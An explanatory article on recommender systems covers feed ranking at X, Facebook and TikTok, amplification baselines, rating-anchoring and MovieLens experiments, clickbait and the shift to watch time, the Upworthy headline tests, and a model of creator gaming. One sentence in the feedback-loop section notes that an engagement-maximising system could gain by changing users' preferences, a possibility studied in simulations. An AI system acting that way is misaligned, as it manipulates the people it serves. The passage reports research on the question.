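# How recommender systems change what people engage with, and whether they change what people want

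## How feeds are ranked, and what counts as changing a preference

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger pool. The items can be posts, videos, films, songs or products. Researchers built the first modern ones in the early 1990s to sort email and news messages. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and TikTok, which launched internationally in 2018, fills its main screen almost entirely with recommendations. Most large social media and video platforms now use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the engagement a model predicts from each user. Engagement means recorded user actions, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Engagement-based ranking is usually compared with the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

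People who worry about recommender systems often confuse the claim that ranking changes what users see and do with the claim that it changes what they want. Evidence for the first claim is much easier to get, and it can look like evidence for the second. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how a platform puts a feed together.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

X, called Twitter until July 2023, publishes code for its main feed, "For You", so outsiders can see in some detail how the feed is ranked. X (2026) described the steps in the notes to its May release.

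When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. A second searches the rest of the platform. It converts the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A first round of filters then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

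Next, a model predicts how likely the user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, block its author or take other actions. The May notes list fifteen such actions. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and it bases its predictions on the user's past likes, replies and other actions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which follows a single post through the 2025 version of the code, calls each of these predictions a "head".

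The software then combines the predictions into one number, a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user takes action i on this post, and wᵢ is a weight that the company sets. On 13 August 2026 X published the weights it was using. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language report on the release, gives a long list that includes these:

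| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Click "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The last figure led to a rumour that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Antipov writes that X added a note to the code the next day to correct it. The weights multiply the predicted probability that a viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score if its weight were small.

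In an invented example, the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested". Its score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or about 0.057. Post B has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and the same 0.1% chance of "not interested". Its score is 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.043, or about 0.127, so it ranks above A even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. If B's chance of "not interested" rose to 0.3%, its score would drop to about 0.04, below A's.

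Much of a feed's ranking therefore depends on the weights, which companies revise often. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026) notes that X kept the additive formula when it updated its prediction model in January 2026, and that the August weights cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72. An experiment on X's feed therefore tests the feed only as it was that month.

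*A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes several adjustments to the sum that also affect the order of posts. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. The code can lift one post by a little-known author to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place, and another step spreads out posts that resemble each other. Scoring narrows a few thousand candidates to 50. Final filters then remove spam, violent material and the like, and the feed shows 35 posts.

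Facebook works in much the same order. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a document the company updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook ranks posts from friends, Pages and groups. A lightweight model first cuts the pool to about 500 posts. Other models then predict what the user will do, including how likely they are to scroll past a post, click "Show more", or follow a link out of Facebook, and how long they will then stay away. The system sorts the posts by a relevance score while keeping some variety of formats. A separate system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, picks suggested posts from accounts the user may not follow. In the video tab, the first cut leaves about 1,000 videos, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*.

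*X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which is about TikTok and not X, describes a new way of gathering candidate videos. Engineers tested it by comparing engagement between users with and without it. Over two launches, engagement with the type of content it targets rose by about 4.1%, and overall engagement rose by 0.011%. Unless that content is a very small part of TikTok, users mostly swapped one kind of video for another. As Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, platforms run such tests routinely, but outside researchers have restricted access to the results.

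*Recommended Selves* (2026) treats the weighted sum as the core of ranking but repeats an earlier observation that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". The filters and spacing rules above, for example, serve other goals. Published weights show how much a predicted reply counts in the ranking, but not how the learned model makes that prediction, so they don't make a feed transparent. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment on the January 2026 release, raises this problem because the role of X's Grok model in choosing posts remained unclear.

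### Amplification and its baselines

According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, X presented the August release as a way for users to check whether the platform was limiting the reach of their posts. Checking this requires comparing a post's reach with the reach it would otherwise have had. Algorithmic amplification, the extra exposure a ranking system gives content, is also measured against a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline can change whether the same content counts as amplified or reduced.

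Suppose 12 of every 100 posts in someone's ranked feed are about politics. A chronological feed would show 20, because the accounts this person follows are fairly political, and a random draw from everything on the platform would show 5. Ranking has therefore cut this person's exposure to politics by 40% relative to the chronological feed, but multiplied it by 2.4 relative to the random draw. Both figures are correct. Audits of Twitter express the comparison as an amplification ratio. Jonathan Stray and colleagues concluded in a 2024 review that amplification is not a well-defined measure for most recommender systems. That seems too harsh on a study that names its baseline, though fair to most public uses of the word.

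Researchers most often compare ranked feeds with a chronological feed, partly because it already exists. Facebook users can choose one, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Researchers can assign real people to a chronological feed for weeks. But it contains nothing from accounts the user doesn't follow, so it provides no baseline for how ranking treats strangers' posts. It also favours the accounts that post most. Earlier recommendations can affect what it shows too, because platforms such as X suggest accounts to follow in the feed, and users who accept those suggestions then see posts from those accounts.

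Random selection doesn't depend on whom a user follows or when something was posted, but it requires choosing a pool of posts to draw from. A sample of every post on a platform would consist mostly of posts a given user wouldn't want, many in languages they can't read. Sampling from the few thousand candidates is more sensible, but the gathering step has already picked those to suit the user, so the comparison misses that step's effect. Users also wouldn't put up with a random feed for long, so it is of little use for studying lasting effects.

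Comparing a platform with a recommender to the same platform without one comes closest to what most people mean when they ask what these systems do to us. Without a recommender, people would search, visit the pages of accounts they know, open links from friends, or put the phone down. If they use the platform less, any difference in their views or mood could come just as easily from spending less time there as from seeing different content. It is also hard to say what people could still use on TikTok without its recommender.

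Another option is to compare a recommender with a worse one. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports an experiment at Netflix, cites an estimate that going back to the standard method of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which people watch something by 4%. This comparison indicates the value of ten years of engineering, but it leaves out any effect that both systems have.

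### Exposure, behaviour, attitudes and preferences

Researchers are somewhat inconsistent in the terms they use for how recommenders affect people. Pappalardo and colleagues reviewed 144 studies and note that "polarisation" alone has at least twelve definitions in the literature. Four terms are enough for most purposes.

Exposure is what appears on a person's screen. Behaviour is what the person then does, such as clicking, watching, replying or buying. An attitude is a person's view of an issue, group or public figure, and researchers usually measure it by survey. A preference is what a person would choose from a given set of options, and a preference shift is a change in what they would choose from the same set.

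Suppose a user clicks on 20% of the cooking items in her feed. When 10 of every 100 items are about cooking, she clicks on 2. The platform then changes the ranking so that 30 of every 100 are about cooking, and she clicks on 6. Her clicks on cooking have tripled because her exposure has tripled. Her preference hasn't changed, since she still clicks on one cooking item in five, but a chart of her clicks would look like growing interest in cooking. A preference shift would be a change in the 20% while the mix of items in her feed stayed the same.

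Now suppose she had clicked on 9 of the 30. Her rate would be up to 30%, with four of her seven extra clicks due to the longer menu and three to the higher rate. Even those three are weak evidence of a changed preference, because the new ranking may have found better recipes or moved them to the top of the screen, where people click more. A fall in her rate would be weak evidence too. Thirty cooking items may bore her, so that her rate falls to 15%, though she would be as keen as ever if the feed went back to ten. "The same menu" has to mean items of the same quality in the same positions, and the clearest test is to return her to the old feed and count again.

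One person's clicks on 10 items would be too few to detect a shift in click rate from 20% to 30%. The shift would raise the expected number of clicks from 2 to 3, but chance alone typically moves the number by about 1.3 in either direction. Detecting a shift of that size takes many users or a long record, and preferably random assignment to feeds.

A click rate is also only a revealed preference, meaning one inferred from what a person does, and it can differ from the stated preference, which is what the person says they want when asked. Engagement can also change without a change in attitude. A voter whose feed fills up with posts from the opposing party may reply to far more of them but still hold the same view of that party.

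### The feedback loop

A user's feed soon changes because the user's own behaviour helps determine what it shows. The system shows some items, the user acts on a few, and the platform logs those actions. The log becomes training data and input for the model that selects the next items.

Imagine that the same user likes cooking and gardening equally, and clicks on 20% of the items she sees about each. By chance, her feed starts with 30 cooking items and 10 gardening items, so the log records 6 clicks on cooking and 2 on gardening. A system that only counted clicks would infer that she prefers cooking three to one and show her more of it, making the next log more lopsided. Dividing clicks by the number of items shown corrects this simple case, because both rates come out at 20%. It doesn't help with subjects the system has stopped showing, which have no click rate. It also misleads if the system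 has learned to show cooking in the hour before dinner, when she is more likely to click on it.

Years of such logs might show a user's feed and clicks both shifting towards cooking. She may have taken up cooking, and the system followed. The system may have started showing her more cooking while she kept clicking on 20% of it. Or the extra exposure may have given her a taste for it. All three histories can leave the same record, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. A system trained to maximise engagement over many future steps could even gain by changing the 20% itself, a possibility that researchers have explored in simulations. Pappalardo and colleagues say that observational studies in general struggle to establish cause for reasons like these. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, on the 2023 code release, cautions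 against reading a ranking score as a measure of reach, since reach also emerges from users and the algorithm acting on each other.

To measure a feed's effect, researchers can change it for some people at random and leave it alone for others. But when many people respond well to a post on Instagram, it moves up in other people's feeds, according to Meta's *Explaining ranking*. The treated group therefore helps shape what the control group sees, and Pappalardo and colleagues warn that the comparison may give a biased estimate of the effect. An experiment that re-ranks the feeds of a few thousand volunteers can't show what would happen if the whole platform changed.

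*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports that in the Netflix experiment, the gains in engagement held steady or grew for as long as the new recommendations ran, which rules out a brief novelty effect. This result can't show whether viewers' tastes had changed, because that would take a measurement after everyone was using the same recommendation system again. Any claim that a feed has changed people therefore has to specify which of the four changed, against what baseline, and for how long.

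## Rating experiments: whether a recommendation changes what people say they like

Some film sites ask people to rate what they watch and also predict the rating each person will give. Researchers can show false predictions to a random subset of people and check whether their ratings shift in the same direction. People use a rating to say how much they like an item, so these experiments come closer than click counts to measuring what people like.

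### False predictions

Dan Cosley and colleagues reported the early experiments in *Is seeing believing?* (2003). The experiments used MovieLens, a non-commercial site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, where members rate films and get predictions for films they haven't rated. In one experiment, members re-rated films they had rated before. When they saw no prediction, their new ratings were highly consistent with the old ones. When the researchers showed a "prediction" one point above or below a member's old rating, the new rating tended to move in the same direction. Some ratings changed from negative to positive or the reverse, according to *Good ratings gone bad*, a press release published by innovations-report from the National Science Foundation, which supported the work. In another experiment, members rated films for the first time, and their ratings leaned towards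 the prediction whether it was accurate or false. But members who got inaccurate predictions were less happy with the system, so a site that faked its predictions might lose their trust.

The members who re-rated films had seen them some time before, so their scores may have changed only because they no longer remembered the films well and relied on the number they were shown. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* with three laboratory experiments in which people rated things straight after seeing them. An earlier version of the paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives the detailed results.

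In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it on a five-star scale. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system expected them to give it 4.5 stars, and others that it expected 1.5. Both numbers were made up. People who saw the high number before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, and people who saw the low one gave it 2.78. A control group with no prediction gave it 3.22. The gap between high and low was 0.70 stars, or about 0.7 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average, and an effect of half a standard deviation counts as moderate.)

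For the second experiment, the researchers built a real recommender system from the ratings they had collected in the first. Each of 197 new participants watched a show they hadn't seen before. Some saw the system's true prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw no prediction. Measured relative to the true prediction, ratings were 0.52 stars higher in the raised group than in the lowered group. Showing the true prediction had no detectable effect compared with showing none.

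In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers varied the size of the error:

| Error added to the prediction (stars) | Average rating minus true prediction (stars) |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| 0 | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |

Each star of error in the predicted rating moved the average rating by about 0.35 stars for jokes, and the relationship was roughly linear. The effect was about 0.23 stars for the sitcom and 0.17 for the experiment with various shows. It varied a lot from person to person. Some participants' joke ratings followed the false predictions closely, and a few participants' ratings moved slightly the other way.

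Even a pull of this size affects a system that learns from ratings. Suppose someone would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the system predicts 4. With a pull of 0.35, ratings in such cases will average 3.35. The system's measured error falls from 1 star to 0.65, so it looks more accurate than it is, and its next predictions are based partly on the inflated ratings.

### Anchoring, information or liking

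A prediction could raise a rating without changing how much the person enjoyed the show. One way is through anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards a number they have just seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people to estimate quantities such as how many United Nations members were African countries. The estimates leaned towards the number on the wheel, even though it had nothing to do with the answer. People may also treat the prediction as information. Someone unsure whether a sitcom deserves three stars or four may reasonably give some weight to a prediction presented as matching their taste. Alternatively, the prediction may make people enjoy the show more by putting them in a better mood for it.

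The sitcom experiment tested the last possibility by showing some participants the false prediction only after the episode, when it could no longer affect how they watched. The high number still produced higher ratings, 3.43 stars against 2.88. This gap of 0.55 stars was not detectably different from the 0.70 for people who saw the number first. The number therefore seems to have most of its effect when people decide on a rating. But with only about 30 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed an extra effect of half a star on enjoyment. Seeing the number after the episode could also change how people remember it.

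The researchers tried to separate information from pure anchoring by telling some participants that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative. If only the number mattered, this warning should have made no difference. With the warning, the gap between high and low fell from 0.70 stars to 0.25, too small to distinguish from chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is, and so isn't purely numerical. This is plausible, but the sitcom data support it only weakly. The two gaps differ by 0.45 stars, and the published averages and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.35 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

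Some evidence also suggests that ratings follow numbers unrelated to the item. Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, analysed records from two rating systems and found that people tend to give a high rating after a high one and a low rating after a low one. The link between two ratings weakened as the number of ratings between them grew. Because the records come from ordinary use and not an experiment, part of the pattern could arise from people rating several good films in a row. Yang and colleagues compared the records with models that lacked the bias, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

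How to describe the shifted ratings depends partly on what a preference is. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* treats the prediction as an anchor for a "constructed preference", one that people form when asked for it. Most people have no settled opinion of an obscure sitcom they have just watched, so on this view the false prediction may have no true rating to distort. A later paper, *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, treats the shifted rating as a distorted report and looks for ways to remove the distortion, which makes sense only if people have a preference that the rating fails to express.

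If a preference shift means choosing differently from the same options, the second reading fits the evidence better. People who gave the sitcom an extra half star might have been no more willing to watch another episode. The researchers neither offered them one nor asked for a new rating a week later with no prediction on the screen, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted even until the next day.

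### Expectations and viewing on MovieLens

People usually see recommendations when they are choosing what to watch. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens that measured both what members expected of films and which ones they then watched.

For each of 1,006 members, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes with similar predictions. In each group, they randomly assigned one film to a set that could be recommended, one to a set that could appear only in a survey, and one to a set left out of both. Recommended films appeared among the eight "top picks" on the member's home page, along with their predicted ratings. The survey showed each film's title and poster and asked what rating the member would expect to give it and how certain they were. It also covered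 films from the recommended set, so the researchers could compare how expectations changed with and without a recommendation.

Over about six months, members watched roughly 1.2% of the films in the control set, 1.4% of those in the survey-only set and 3.2% of those in the recommended set. Asking about a film made little difference to whether people watched it, but recommending it more than doubled the rate. These figures use the stricter of two measures of viewing and cover only the groups of three in which at least one film appeared. (The paper's table of results gives the 1.8-point gain as relative to the survey-only set, but its introduction gives it as relative to the control set.)

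Aridor and colleagues attribute much of this gain to information. Members were more likely to watch films they expected to rate highly and less likely to watch films they felt unsure about. A recommendation also raised the chance that a member would open the film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. But in the survey, recommendations had no detectable effect, on average, on members' certainty or on how close their expectations came to the site's predictions. Expectations moved towards the prediction only when members had been unsure, and even at the highest level of uncertainty the estimated movement was about 0.06 stars.

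The measured rise of 0.06 stars in expected quality explains little of the 1.8-percentage-point gain in viewing. One extra star went with about one percentage point more viewing, so the rise would add about 0.06 points. The accompanying fall in uncertainty would add about 0.05, for a total of roughly a tenth of a point. The researchers point out that the survey could measure a changed expectation only if the member hadn't yet watched the film. Those whom a recommendation persuaded most may have already watched it and dropped out of the comparison, which could hide a good deal of persuasion. But recommended films also appeared at the top of the home page, one click from their trailers, while the survey offered no link. Some of the gain the researchers credit to information may come from this better position.

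Neither explanation requires a change in taste. A member who already enjoys slow thrillers may watch a film because she learns that it is one.

Later data suggest that members' expectations reflect tastes the site doesn't know about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used answers to a similar homepage question from 2023 and 2024, which other researchers had released as *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024). In 551 cases, a member said what rating they expected to give a film and then rated it at least a day later. These later ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with members' expectations and 0.34 with the site's predictions (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). If people mostly repeated the site's predictions, the correlation between those predictions and the later ratings should be higher.

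Members might instead have anchored on their own earlier guesses. To check, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years before and then reported as unseen. The guesses couldn't have influenced these ratings, which came first, but the correlation between the two was 0.67. Some members may have half remembered the film, and the sample is unusual because members ignored 98.8% of the prompts. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ratings mainly reflect the number the site displays.

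### Votes and download counts

Most platforms show how many other people liked or bought something, which can influence people much as a prediction can. In the Music Lab experiments, published by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in 2006, about 14,000 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download them. Some saw nothing about other people's choices. Others joined one of eight separate groups and saw how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. Showing the counts made downloads much more unequal across songs, and a song could do well in one group and poorly in another.

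The counts changed behaviour partly by changing which songs people tried, so a song could become a hit in only one group even if everyone's taste stayed the same.

In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on a social news site in which they gave randomly chosen new comments a single upvote. The comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. The random vote carried no information about quality, but readers couldn't know that. They may have copied it, or taken it as a sign that somebody had found the comment worthwhile. False predictions raise the same difficulty. Randomising a number shows that it has an effect, but people who believe the number is genuine can still treat it as information. The final score also combines votes from many readers, so it can rise because more of them vote, even if nobody likes the comment any better.

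A random vote can also affect the person who receives it. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, report a 2022 experiment on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They gave some new questions one or two anonymous upvotes and compared the people who had posted them with a control group, 22,856 people in all. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those who got upvotes had asked another question, against 27.1% of the control group, and 18.4% had answered someone else's question, against 16.3%. A second upvote made no further difference.

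The researchers checked again after eight and twelve weeks. By week twelve they could no longer detect the effect on asking, but they could still detect the effect on answering. The control group had lost more questions from the data, mostly through deletion, but the results held up when the researchers allowed for the worst case. An upvote also makes a question more visible and so more likely to get an answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that this explains little of the rise in asking but a substantial share of the rise in answering. People whose questions were answered seem to have become more willing to answer other people's.

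This is a lasting change in behaviour, but it doesn't show that people came to enjoy answering questions more. An upvote on a question is worth ten reputation points on Stack Overflow, and the median participant started with fifteen. Points unlock privileges such as commenting and voting, so some people may have returned because the extra points brought them much closer to the next privilege.

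## Clickbait, and the move from counting clicks to counting watch time

Clickbait is a title or thumbnail image that attracts clicks by holding back information or by promising more than the item delivers. It can get someone to click without changing what they like. YouTube once chose which videos to recommend by counting clicks, and clicks also moved posts up Facebook's News Feed. Both companies changed their ranking when they saw that this encouraged clickbait.

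### What a click measures

People decide whether to click before they see the item, so a click mostly shows how appealing the title and image made it look. A creator who exaggerates gets extra clicks immediately, and the click count doesn't reflect any disappointment that follows.

Suppose a platform shows two videos 1,000 times each. Video A has an exaggerated title, and most people who click on it soon leave. Video B has an accurate title that attracts fewer people, but they stay.

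| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 10% | 4% |
| Average viewing per click | 20 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Clicks per 1,000 showings | 100 | 40 |
| Viewing per showing | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |

A ranks above B by clicks because it gets 2.5 times as many, but B ranks higher by watch time, with six times A's total. A would match that total if its viewers watched for two minutes on average.

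Counting watch time can still reward exaggeration. If B's maker gives it a more sensational title, the click rate might double to 8% while average viewing time per click falls to 200 seconds because some of the new viewers leave early. Viewing time per showing would still rise from 12 seconds to 16. Under this target, the best strategy may be to oversell a video that people will keep watching anyway.

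### YouTube's change of target

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team was using machine learning to maximise clicks. Views surged. But according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team then noticed that users often hopped between videos instead of finishing long ones.

YouTube's March 2012 post *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced that time watched would become the leading signal for recommendations, though clicks would still count. It compared the old method to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing.

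In a later post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube said its system now favoured videos that increased the time a viewer spent on the whole site, including on the videos that came next. A two-minute video that led to half an hour of further viewing could therefore rank above a ten-minute video after which people left. The company summed up the early results as "less clicking, more watching" and took the extra viewing as a sign that people were happier. That doesn't follow, because a system built to increase viewing time should increase it whether or not viewers are happier.

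By the time of the later post, some creators were already making shorter videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others were making longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither was sure to work. A harder problem is that people may keep watching a stream of videos after they have stopped getting anything out of it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, borrow the word "moreish" for such content and treat it as the watch-time equivalent of a clickbait title.

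YouTube has since added viewer surveys, likes and shares to its signals, according to *What Is YouTube Watch Time?*, a guide from the video analytics company Tubular Labs. In a 2021 YouTube blog post, Goodrow explained that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their watch time as "valued" only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these responses predicts the ratings everyone else would have given.

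The surveys add viewers' stated preferences to those inferred from their behavior, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Creators can't easily influence a survey sent to a few unknown viewers. They can more easily ask for likes, which YouTube's *Spam Policy* allows if they don't offer rewards in return.

### Facebook's demotions

Facebook faced a slightly different problem because many of its posts linked to articles on other sites. In *News Feed FYI*, El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced the company's first measures against clickbait that August. In an initial survey, 80% of the time people had preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Posts that gave little information about the article still got many clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people.

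Facebook began to consider whether people who followed a link spent time away or came straight back. It also compared clicks with likes, comments and shares. Many clicks and little discussion suggested that readers hadn't found the article worthwhile. In April 2016, as Fortune (2016) reported, the company also began predicting how long each user would spend reading an article after clicking.

In August 2016, Facebook Pages were still relying on clickbait. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, described a system that analysed the headlines themselves. Staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait if they withheld information needed to understand the article or exaggerated its contents. Software found phrases that were common in those headlines and rare in others, much as a spam filter does. Facebook ranked posts lower if they came from Pages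 or websites that kept using such headlines, and lifted the penalty if they stopped. Nieman Lab reported that in a 2017 update Facebook also began judging individual posts, and that it planned to extend its tests beyond English.

Publishers can get around each measure. They can pad an article so that readers spend longer away from Facebook looking for the promised fact, and they can avoid the listed phrases. Comparing clicks with likes gives them a reason to beg for likes, and that incentive grew when Facebook gave comments and reshares more weight in 2018. Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* now lists "engagement bait", the term for posts that do this, next to clickbait. The 2014 and 2016 announcements give no figures for how much clickbait the changes removed.

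### The rules in 2026

YouTube now removes the worst clickbait. In December 2024 it announced stronger enforcement against videos whose title or thumbnail promises something the video doesn't deliver, especially about news (YouTube, 2024). One example was a title announcing a president's resignation on a video that never addresses it. Enforcement began in India, at first without penalties for the channel. The current spam policy bans "malicious clickbait", such as a title offering a full sports match on a video that contains only a clip. YouTube can remove the video, stop the channel's advertising income or close the channel. In October 2026 it was testing a way for channels to edit or delete videos that might break the rules (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*).

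The ban covers only malicious deception. If video A in the example roughly matches its title but is badly made, it can stay up and has to be handled through ranking.

In July 2026, YouTube also tightened its conditions for earning advertising income to exclude what it calls "inauthentic content", according to Pal (2026), in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*. This includes repetitive, low-quality videos and emotionally manipulative ones, according to TechNews (2026), in *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*. YouTube has also been testing viewer surveys to find low-quality AI videos. But creators who never appear on camera complain that its crackdown hurts them too, writes Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. When YouTube announced a new way of counting views in August, creators feared that it would bring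 more AI videos, according to Mendez (2026), in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*.

Facebook mostly leaves clickbait up but shows it to fewer people. Meta's *Clickbait Links* applies this to posts that create misleading expectations about an article, for example with "You won't believe..." or a string of exclamation marks. The size of the reduction can depend on the poster's record and the system's confidence, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*. In April 2025, Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* also announced lower reach for accounts whose captions are unrelated to the picture or video.

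Meta kept its rule on clickbait links but removed fourteen other demotions in July 2025, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. These included the demotions for sensationalist health posts and for websites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

### The Upworthy headline experiments

The best public evidence on what makes people click comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 and famous for its clickbait. Its editors often wrote 25 headlines for a story, chose a few, and showed them to visitors at random to see which got the most clicks. The company later let researchers publish more than 32,000 of its tests as the Upworthy Research Archive.

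Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, started with 22,743 tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. They kept the 12,448 that compared headlines. These covered 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy showed about 205 million times, with an average click rate of 1.39%. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject.

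In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks per 10,000 showings. Each positive word lowered the rate by 1.0%. A single test is far too small to reveal such effects, because the average headline got only about 52 clicks. An extra negative word would add about one click, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 7.

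As Robertson and colleagues had predicted, words expressing sadness raised the click rate and words expressing joy lowered it. They had also expected fear and anger to raise it, but fear lowered it and anger had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more for what people share in public than for what they read in private.

These results have held up fairly well. The researchers registered their hypotheses before they received the main part of the data. LMU's *A new take on an old adage* reports that two groups had submitted almost identical findings to the same journal in the same week and then collaborated.

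Matias (2024), one of the researchers who compiled the archive, later reported that 22% of its tests, run from June 2013 to January 2014, may not have been properly random. The likely cause was a cache, which stores ready-made pages to help a site handle heavy traffic. It probably showed every visitor the same headline until the stored page expired, then switched to another, so the headline people saw depended on when they visited. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

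Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025) reproduced both main findings in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*. When they judged each headline's tone with two large language models instead of word lists, negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer, so the second finding is less secure. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied 43,932 headlines from the archive in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* and found that references to group identity add to the effect of negative language.

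These experiments are only partly about clickbait, because a negative headline can be accurate. They also measured clicks, not whether readers were glad they had clicked. But they do show how choosing headlines by clicks can pull a publisher away from its aims. Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet, yet in its tests, headlines with more negative words got slightly but consistently more clicks.

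### A model of what creators make

Immorlica and colleagues study this pull on creators with a mathematical model. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much effort to put into quality, q, and how much "gaming", g, to use. Gaming means anything that raises engagement but makes the item worse for the user, such as a sensational title. In one version of the model:

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

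benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so gaming takes less effort than quality. The user's tolerance for gaming is t, and α is the benefit of an item made with no effort. An item with a benefit of zero is exactly as good as whatever else the user could be doing. The user would accept any item with a benefit of at least zero, and the platform shows the most engaging of these. A creator earns 1 each time the platform shows their item.

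Suppose t and α are both 1. A creator can then use up to 1 unit of gaming without any quality and still keep the user. Using 1.5 units requires 0.5 units of quality, and using 2 units requires 1. Because quality makes users tolerate more gaming, creators who compete on engagement increase both together. This would explain why well-made videos often have lurid thumbnails.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated how angry each post's author seemed in their feeds. They used anger as a measure of gaming and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The two were weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a poor measure of quality because they are themselves engagement. If angry posts attract more likes, the correlation would appear even if those posts were no better made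 than others.

The model's main warning concerns users' welfare. Take two competing creators, let gaming cost nothing, and keep t and α at 1 for every user. The formulas then give these averages for the item a user sees:

| How the platform chooses | Quality | Gaming | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

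Engagement ranking gets users better-made items than random choice does, but creators add gaming until users get no benefit. With random choice, creators have no reason to work on quality or gaming, and users keep the basic benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is always worse for users than random choice if all users are alike and α is above zero. If α is zero or less, both leave users with no benefit.

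When users differ in their tolerance, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random choice. It can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, though a real platform can't observe quality directly.

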